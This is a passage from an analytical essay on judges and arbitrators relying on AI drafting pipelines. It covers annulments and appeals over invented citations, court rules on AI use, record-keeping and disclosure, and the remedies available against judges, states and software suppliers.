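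A Quebec court asked to annul an award may not review the merits, and even a clear legal mistake is not a reason to annul. It can annul an award if the arbitrator seriously departed from the agreed procedure, so Sheehan had to find a fault in how Jeanniot reached the decision. There was no expert evidence that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan applied the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, and concluded from the invented authorities that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. On 22 April 2026 he annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

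Five invented authorities are good evidence that Jeanniot used a model and didn't check its output, but much weaker evidence that the model chose the result. He may have looked at the dates, concluded that the notice was more than two years late, and asked a model for supporting cases. Real law might have supported him, because Sheehan himself cited a Court of Appeal decision that upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract. But the answer was uncertain, because another arbitrator had apparently decided the same issue differently.

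Sheehan reasoned that the invented cases were central to the award, so a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made Jeanniot reconsider. This puts the burden of the uncertainty on the arbitrator, which seems fair because only he knows how he reached his decision. But it stretches delegation to cover signing a text without checking it. Other courts could apply the same reasoning to a human judge who had a firm view of the outcome but never verified the law in a pipeline's draft.

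Sheehan wrote that minor use of AI, or a wrong reference on a less important issue, might lead to a different result. He also distinguished Canadian cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that shows immigration officers the information in an application. Refused applicants argued that the software had affected the fairness of the process, but they lost because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. According to the immigration department, Chinook had no AI and no decision-making algorithm, so it was also much further from making decisions than a language-model pipeline is.

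### FJL v TGO

The High Court of South Africa dealt with similar mistakes in *FJL v TGO* (2026). A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a public one. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench, ruled for the mother. In a later judgment, he ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal. The father's lawyers found citation errors in that later judgment, and the mother's lawyers agreed with their list. The court refers to 11 discrepancies, although its table has 12 entries.

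Most of the errors involved real cases. Some citations led to the wrong case, and some quotations combined passages from different judgments. The acting judge also cited a case that did not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs. His judgment credited the mother's lawyer with some references she had never given. A person working from messy notes could mix up quotations or citation numbers, so those errors are weaker evidence of AI than the invented case.

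All three appeal judges kept the children at the school. Two thought the order was right and declined to discuss AI. Judge Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She suspected that AI had produced the *Lubbe* reference but made no finding. She also thought it would be improper to ask the acting judge about it privately, where the parties could not follow the conversation.

She started from section 34 of South Africa's constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided "by the application of law" in a fair public hearing before a court. She argued that invented cases and jumbled quotations are not law, because other people must be able to find the law and check it. A judgment must also reflect the judge's considered view, since reasons explain the result to the parties and discourage arbitrary decisions. If she had been able to conclude that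 "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of section 34 and of the judicial oath.

That last statement doesn't bind other courts, because it concerned facts that she did not find. Still, the argument about the judge's considered view matters more for pipelines, because it would apply to a machine's decision even if every citation were accurate. Making a pipeline more reliable would not answer it. The argument about invented law would apply equally to a judgment that a person wrote without help.

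Opperman then reconsidered the school order using real authorities and reached the same result as the acting judge. Sheehan could not do this with the Quebec award, which helps explain why only the order survived. Opperman also said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers. An acting judge remains an enrolled lawyer, so the council can investigate even after the appointment ends.

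Opperman quoted a July 2026 decision of India's Supreme Court, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which treats a decision based on invented precedents as no decision at all, whether or not the precedents affected the result. This rule is easy to apply because a court only has to check the citations, not determine who made the decision. But it could undo a correct decision over one bad reference, and it would not catch a machine's decision that cites only real cases.

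### What the rules permit

Opperman reviewed the position in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the United States and found general acceptance of AI for summaries, research, editing, administrative work and drafting support, as long as the judge verifies the output. One English appeal judge, Lord Justice Birss, has publicly described using ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment. Opperman rejected the use of AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". The second phrase fits a judge step whose output nobody checks.

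UK guidance makes judges personally responsible for everything they issue in their name. The guidelines that Quebec's courts adopted in September 2026 allow certain supporting tasks, but CFJC Today reports that AI may not replace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation. Quebec's courts' *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) presents the guidelines as recommendations, intended especially for courts without an approved tool of their own. A judge who ignored them would therefore not automatically be breaking a binding rule.

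Draft regulations in India would prohibit the use of AI to reach decisions (Bakshi, June 2026, *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*). Similarly, a 2022 opinion by China's Supreme People's Court bars AI from deciding in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and allows judges to use its output only for reference. Brazil's National Council of Justice, in Resolution 615 of 2025, allows generative AI to help write decisions but requires the judge to review the output and take full responsibility for it.

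All these rules forbid letting AI decide cases, but they are less clear about drafting. Accounts of the Quebec trial also differ. Millán (2025), in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, reported that judges would get help with draft judgments, while the court's own account excludes drafting judgments but includes revising text. Help with drafting could mean correcting a judge's paragraph or writing all the findings and the order, and only the second could let the model decide the case.

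The European Union's AI Act regulates the software as well as its use. It treats a system as high-risk if a court uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case, with exceptions for some narrow or preparatory tasks. The six-stage program would almost certainly qualify, because it does all of these. The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it properly and it records events automatically. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A court planning to use a pipeline therefore needs to check which date is in force.

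### Applying the rules to the six-stage program

The table shows what kind of help each stage resembles and what the human judge would still have to do in the Song case. The table is an interpretation of the general rules, because no court has ruled on this program.

| Stage | Type of help | What the human judge still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Case structurer | Summarising the file | Check the file for missing evidence, such as the doctor's opinion |
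| Legal search | Research | Confirm that the provisions exist, are in force and apply |
| Fact analyser | Organising the evidence, if it stops there | Decide how the injury happened and what each side has proved |
| Damages calculator | Arithmetic, if the judge has chosen the inputs | Decide which losses count, who bears what share and how much to award for distress |
| Judgment drafter | Writing under direction, if the judge has already decided | Decide the outcome and adopt the reasons |
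| Judge step | Editing and checking | Review every change to the findings, law or order |

The fact analyser is the hardest stage to defend as assistance. Arthur Goldstuck, the technology analyst whom Mawson interviewed, would let a judge ask AI to find contradictions in the evidence. The judge would then decide what they mean and whether a witness is credible. The fact analyser finds the contradictions and makes those decisions itself, then passes its conclusions on as "verified facts". To fit the Quebec guidelines, it would have to stop after listing the conflicting statements and wait for the human judge's findings.

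The calculator has a similar problem because it does more than add up Song's bills: its total includes 3,000 yuan for distress, and choosing that sum is a decision. If the human judge entered the proved losses, the kindergarten's share of liability and the sum for distress, the calculator would only assist the judge. In the published program, models supply those inputs too.

Rules that cover one task at a time can fail to address the combined effect of several tasks. A judge may receive a summary, a list of laws, a calculation and a draft, each of which looks like ordinary help. If the judge accepts them all without opening the file, nothing is left for the judge to decide. The Tribunal administratif du travail, a Quebec labour tribunal, addresses this better in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which require the judge who examined a case to decide it on the evidence.

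### Records that would show who decided

A party usually can't prove that a machine decided its case. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* explains why in South Africa: deliberations are confidential, no rule gives parties access to a judge's drafting process, and courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is strong evidence against it. In *FJL v TGO*, even a list of errors that both sides accepted did not lead to a finding that anyone had used AI. Sheehan could infer delegation because every authority behind the arbitrator's reasoning was false, but a pipeline that cites only real cases would not leave that evidence.

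The most useful record would be a short, dated note of the human judge's own conclusions, written before the judge sees a draft. In the Song case, the judge might put the kindergarten's share at 80%, find no proof of a need for future treatment, and set 3,000 yuan for distress. The note would serve the same purpose as Reynolds's directions to his assistant. A draft awarding 44,520 yuan would clearly conflict with it, and the judge would be less likely to anchor on the draft. But the judge would have to study the file before using the pipeline, which would take up some of the time the pipeline was supposed to save.

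A court could also save the inputs and outputs of every stage, including the search results, prompts and successive drafts. These would show, for instance, whether the 40,000 yuan for future treatment first appeared in the fact analyser or the judge step. The record would also need to identify the exact version of each model. The six-stage program returns none of the intermediate results, so a court would have to add this storage.

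Finally, the system could log which documents the human judge opened and what they changed. This is weaker evidence, because a judge can open a medical report without reading it. But if a judge signed a long judgment one minute after receiving it and never opened the file, it would be hard to argue that they had considered the case.

Detailed logs conflict with the secrecy of deliberations, especially if an outside company stores them. Whether information given to an AI tool enters its database and may reach other users depends on the tool and its settings, so Sheehan's general statement that it does is too broad. A court would still need to control who has access. It could keep the records itself, under seal, and release them only to an appeal court or disciplinary body dealing with a specific complaint. Brazil's resolution similarly lets judges choose whether to mention AI help in a decision,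 but requires the court's internal system to record it automatically for monitoring and possible audits.

### Whether to tell the parties

Official guidance differs on whether judges should disclose their use of AI. According to Webber Wentzel, guidance for England and Wales, updated in October 2025, says that judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment, including work done with AI. New Zealand's guidance tells judges they don't need to disclose using a chatbot. The Council of Europe's December 2025 guidelines, however, state that parties have a right to know which parts of a decision involved help from generative AI. Webber Wentzel found no binding rule anywhere that requires judges to disclose AI use.

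Media reports suggest that South Africa's draft policy would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI to a court document, name the tool and say what it contributed. The judiciary has not published the draft, and Mawson reported in October 2026 that it was still unfinished.

The best argument against disclosing AI use is that judges don't usually describe what their clerks did. They answer for the reasons in the judgment, and the parties can challenge those reasons whoever wrote the first draft. A general duty to disclose could also lead to disputes over harmless uses, such as correcting grammar. And a party might distrust a sound judgment just because it mentions AI.

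The comparison with clerks is imperfect because models can invent authorities that look just like real ones. Webber Wentzel argues that this defeats a judge's usual way of reviewing a text. Disclosing AI use lets a party know what to check first, as in the Mercedes dispute. It would also let an appeal court test the judge's account of what happened instead of guessing from the errors. Disclosure matters in arbitration for a further reason. Parties can agree to give AI a larger role, as they do with the American Arbitration Association's program, but only if they know about it.

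These arguments support disclosing contributions that could affect the result, rather than every use. Song would learn almost nothing from a sentence in the judgment that the judge "used AI". A more useful statement would be that a model summarised the medical evidence and proposed the damages, and that the judge read the original reports and set the final figures. If that statement were false, a disciplinary body would also have something specific to investigate.

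Voluntary disclosure works poorly because it exposes honest judges to criticism, while those who say nothing are unlikely to be found out. A duty to disclose would reduce that problem, but checking compliance would require automatic records.

If the parties learn about the model's role only from the judgment, they may have to appeal to correct a mistake. Letting them check the case structurer's summary before drafting begins, as in the American Arbitration Association's process, could avoid some of those appeals.

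## What happens when the output is wrong

A party that finds a mistake in a judgment can ask the court to correct it, appeal, complain about the judge or, in some countries, claim compensation. If the court in the Song case signed the draft that awarded 44,520 yuan instead of 12,520, the kindergarten would owe 32,000 yuan too much. Whether it got that money back would depend on which remedy it used and what it could prove.

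| Remedy | What the party has to show | Does it need proof of AI use? | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A slip in the text | No | A corrected text |
| Appeal | An error of law or fact that mattered | No | A new decision or a rehearing |
| Annulment of an arbitration award | A serious fault in the procedure | Usually, if the complaint is delegation | A new arbitration |
| Damages from the judge | That the act was not judicial, or that the judge had no jurisdiction at all | Proof may not help | Usually nothing |
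| Discipline | Misconduct | Depends on the rule | A sanction, but the judgment stands |
| Damages from the state | A law that allows the claim, often only for very serious errors | Usually not | Money |
| Damages from the supplier | A defect that caused a loss the law covers | Yes | Money |

### Correction by the same court

American federal courts can correct clerical mistakes, and errors from oversight or omission, under Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule covers slips in recording a decision, such as typing 12,250 instead of 12,520. It probably wouldn't help if the case structurer had dropped the doctor's opinion from Song's file, because the judgment would accurately record what the judge had decided on incomplete facts.

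Judge Wingate relied on this rule when he replaced his Mississippi order, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*. But some of the errors were hard to describe as clerical. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the original order claimed, without evidence, that three colleges had already cancelled programmes because of the law. This claim was part of the case for blocking it.

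The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist, although the news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025. A court that corrects only the errors a party complains about can easily miss an invented case elsewhere in the same text.

Replacing an order can also hide the evidence. Wingate gave the new version the original's date and refused to put the original back on the public docket. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that he and Judge Neals both later said they had posted notices of the removals. A notice doesn't show what the withdrawn text contained, though, and the appeals court could read Wingate's first order only because the state had filed a copy as an exhibit.

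### Appeal

On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued after his first order. It also gave the case to a different judge, which it rarely does. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the appeals court blamed the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", for ignoring the governing law. The state didn't have to prove which errors came from a machine, because the result of the appeal didn't depend on whether the district court or the AI was responsible.

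The ruling doesn't establish that an invented case alone is enough to overturn a decision. Two of the three judges also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, and the third agreed only with the outcome. At the hearing, one judge went further and asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. An appellant usually has to persuade the court that an error mattered, but this question shifts the burden to the side defending the order. That seems fair when nobody outside the judge's chambers can know how the invented material affected the result.

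Much of the harm fell on the teachers, students and others who had won the injunction. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, and a new judge must take over proceedings on which the plaintiffs had already spent about 16 months. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the plaintiffs caused the errors.

Errors in findings of fact are harder to appeal. Under Rule 52, an American appeal court can set aside a trial judge's findings only if they are clearly erroneous, and it must give weight to the judge's opportunity to assess the witnesses. Such deference makes little sense if the judge merely signed findings produced by a fact analyser, which never observed the witnesses. But the appeal court would normally not know this, so it would still defer to the findings.

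An appeal is also only worth the trouble when the error is large. The kindergarten has good reason to appeal when 32,000 yuan is at stake. If the pipeline had missed a receipt for 300 yuan of Song's transport costs, the family would probably not appeal even if they noticed. In China, a party normally has 15 days from receiving a judgment to appeal, which is enough time to look up a citation but not much time to compare a long judgment with the whole file.

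### Annulment of an award

In the Quebec arbitration case, the claimants showed that the authorities cited in the award did not exist, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). They could check this using public information, without access to the arbitrator's files. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* notes that the use of AI was not in itself the issue.

After the annulment, the care provider had to argue its claim for payment again, more than eight months after the original award. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

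An earlier American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, shows how hard it is to prove the same complaint without a list of invented cases. A consumer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute with the games company Valve. Part of his evidence was ChatGPT's own opinion. According to the petition, quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or AI had written one paragraph, and it answered that the awkward and repetitive wording suggested AI.

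That is very weak evidence, because people also write awkward and repetitive paragraphs. A federal court never assessed it or decided whether the consumer's complaint had merit. Bloomberg Government reports that the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, because the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 required for the other route into federal court.

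### Suing the judge

In most cases, an American judge can't be sued for damages over a ruling, however bad it was. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided on 12 August 2026, a federal court in Nevada applied this rule to an allegation that a judge had let AI make the whole decision.

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the state judge in his divorce. She had denied five of his motions in a single order on the ground that they lacked a required section, the "memorandum of points and authorities". Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that Phillips had included the phrase, but not in capital letters. Phillips concluded that AI had reviewed the motions and missed it, and that Parlade had not checked the result.

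This inference is weak because a language model would probably recognise the phrase with or without capitals, while a simple text search or a hurried clerk might miss it. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies*, adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, in its *Order to Show Cause* (2025), also counted at least ten federal cases that Phillips had brought over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, none of them successful.

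Judicial immunity has two exceptions: acts that are not judicial, and acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction", as when a judge who handles only wills conducts a criminal trial. Phillips argued that a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act, and that delegating the whole decision took it outside the judge's jurisdiction.

Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments. She applied a four-part test, in reasoning quoted at length in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered* (2026). A court asks whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned Phillips's own case, and he had not alleged that anything happened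 outside chambers. He also cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction. Navarro dismissed the lawsuit permanently.

Immunity depends on the kind of act the judge performed, not on how she reached the decision. A judge who signs a pipeline's output without reading it has still issued a ruling. Delegation could undo the Quebec award without affecting Parlade's immunity because the Quebec court was deciding whether the award should stand, while Navarro was deciding whether the judge should pay.

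Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether such use would be lawful. She also left open whether a separate rule, which stops federal trial courts from acting as appeal courts for state judgments, would have blocked the case. The case did not involve software that issues rulings without a judge. Other courts don't have to follow a single trial court's decision, and a better-supported case might lead to a fuller discussion. But the result fits older law so closely that a different outcome seems unlikely.

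### Why judges have immunity

Judicial immunity is meant to let judges decide cases without fear of being sued by the losing side, and to send complaints to an appeal court instead. Without it, judges might rule for whichever side was more likely to sue. The US Supreme Court took the principle very far in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). A judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing or notice to the girl, and the Court held that he was immune.

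Two recent cases show the limits of judicial immunity. In July 2026, a federal judge held that a former Georgia judge was immune from a lawsuit for temporarily jailing a young woman over her "daddy issues" (Manins, 2026, *Embattled ex-judge beats lawsuit by woman jailed over ‘daddy issues’*). A federal appeal court held that immunity did not cover a Michigan judge who staged a hearing for a teenager who had fallen asleep on a field trip (Reason, 2026, *Michigan judge can be sued for livestreaming a mock hearing*). Signing a bad draft in a real case is much closer to the first situation than the second.

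In his Reason commentary on the Nevada ruling, the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that parties can still raise AI use on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. Critics can answer that this leaves only those two remedies, and neither compensates anyone. An appeal can replace a wrong judgment but doesn't pay for the business that failed while the party waited, and discipline may punish the judge without changing the judgment. Both also depend on someone noticing the error.

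That is a good argument for compensation from another source, but a weaker one for making judges pay. If judges were personally liable for AI errors, they might stop using a program that reduces errors overall, and losing parties would have a new reason to allege AI use on evidence as weak as missing capital letters.

### Discipline

A disciplinary body can investigate how a judge worked, which an appeal court usually can't. It can also act after the appeal is over, as with the South African referral in *FJL v TGO*. But the person complaining often has to supply the evidence. The Arizona Commission on Judicial Conduct (2026) requires clear and convincing evidence of a violation, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not". It also can't change a ruling.

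The situation may be even more difficult in American federal courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Upshot Of The Wynn and Boasberg Complaints* (2026) argues, based on two complaints unrelated to AI, that the judiciary will not make its own inquiries and leaves the whole burden of proof to the complainant. A party who suspects that a judge signed a draft without reading it would need the pipeline's logs to prove it, but could not use the complaint to get them.

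Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* quotes two law professors on the Neals and Wingate orders. Christina Frohock notes that lawyers must certify that their filings have a basis in fact and law but that judges face no similar rule, and that nobody could force the two judges to explain themselves. Bruce Green considers citing nonexistent decisions a breach of the duty to work competently and diligently, whether or not AI was the cause. He still thought sanctions over a single incident highly unlikely, though state judges face a greater risk. Both judges eventually explained themselves after a senator with no power over their rulings asked, but few losing parties can count on that kind of help.

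A bill introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority" (Queens Daily Eagle, *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, 2026). The state's judicial conduct commission would then consider how culpable the judge was, whether the fabrication affected the outcome and whether to impose a sanction. The bill would make discipline easier in one respect, because a complainant could show the fabrication by searching a legal database.

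The bill's sponsor, State Senator Michelle Hinchey, plans to push for it in the 2027 session. As described, the bill would not cover a judge whose pipeline overlooked a medical report or applied a real case to the wrong point. It could even lead judges to take time away from reading the file to check that cases exist.

### Claims against the state

A claim against the state is attractive because the court chose the pipeline and set the judges' workload, and the state can afford to pay. It also needn't matter whether the mistake began with a model or a person, because the state is responsible for the court's decision as a whole.

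The law rarely allows such claims for an ordinary wrong judgment. American states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court. China's State Compensation Law covers wrongful imprisonment, but in civil cases it mainly covers unlawful coercive measures and mistakes in enforcing judgments. The kindergarten therefore probably couldn't use it to recover an award based on a wrong finding.

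Compensation is somewhat easier to get under European Union law. In *Köbler v Austria* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a country can owe compensation when its court of last resort breaks EU law. The breach must be manifest, meaning obvious and serious, and must have directly caused the loss. Relying on an invented regulation might well qualify, but missing a document probably would not, unless the omission also led to a clear breach of EU law. Since the rule concerns courts of last resort, a party usually has to use its appeals first.

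### Claims against the supplier

The supplier's contract is with the court, so a losing party normally can't use it to claim damages. Such contracts also tend to limit the supplier's liability to its customer. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users, for instance, cap its liability at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever is higher. They also forbid using output about a person to make decisions that have a legal effect on that person. A court's negotiated contract may be quite different, but courts seldom publish these terms.

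Product-liability law makes producers pay for harm from defective products, even without a contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, such as an extra 32,000 yuan on a judgment. American product-liability law generally excludes such losses too, and this is the main weakness of product liability here.

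A party would also have to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused the judgment. One wrong draft doesn't prove a defect, since every language model makes some mistakes. The supplier could also argue that it sold a drafting assistant, and that the judge's independent decision caused the loss. This defence becomes stronger the more a court insists that its judges decide every case themselves. Saved outputs from each stage would help a party answer it, for example by showing that the error began in the search results, but the party would first have to get them.

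No court appears to have decided a claim like this from someone who lost a case because of a faulty court tool. In the closest reported case, a lawyer sued OpenAI and the court officials who had referred her for discipline after she filed a brief with AI errors. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports that the officials were immune and that the federal court declined to hear the state-law product-liability claims against OpenAI, so it did not decide whether those claims had merit.

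### Blame without control

The supplier's contract protects it and immunity protects the state, so most of the blame falls on the judge who signed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, despite having had little control over what went wrong.

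The argument fits some judicial errors much better than others. Anyone who looked up *Cousins* would have found that it did not exist, so it is fair to blame a judge who signed without checking. It is less fair to blame a judge who had half an hour for the Song case and received a fluent draft that omitted the doctor's opinion. Finding the omission would have required rereading the whole file, and the court may have bought the pipeline to spare judges that work. If so, the judge's signature serves mostly to show the public whom to blame.

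Those who would hold the judge solely responsible reply that this gives judges a reason to check the output. This is a serious reply, because only the judge can refuse to sign the judgment. If the judge, the court's administrators and the supplier shared the blame, each could assume that another had caught the mistake. A judge who is solely responsible has a motive to open the file, demand the search results or refuse to use a program that hides them. The parties also get one identifiable person who must answer for the reasons.

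But the incentive depends on consequences, which are mild for most judges. Judges are immune from damages, and federal judges are unlikely to be disciplined, so the main risks are reversal and embarrassment. Green thought embarrassment would be enough to make Neals and Wingate more careful, and it may well be enough for judges whose errors are reported in the press. It gives judges much less reason to search for missing documents, because those omissions rarely become public. Incentives also cannot give judges the time to read a file or remove their tendency to trust a machine's output.

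A better arrangement would keep the judge answerable to the parties for every word of the judgment but assess personal fault by which errors the judge could realistically have caught. The New York bill's question about culpability allows for this. A judge who never opened a short file would have no excuse. If the court gave its judges four minutes per case and a program that discarded its search results, the people who made those choices should also have to answer for them.
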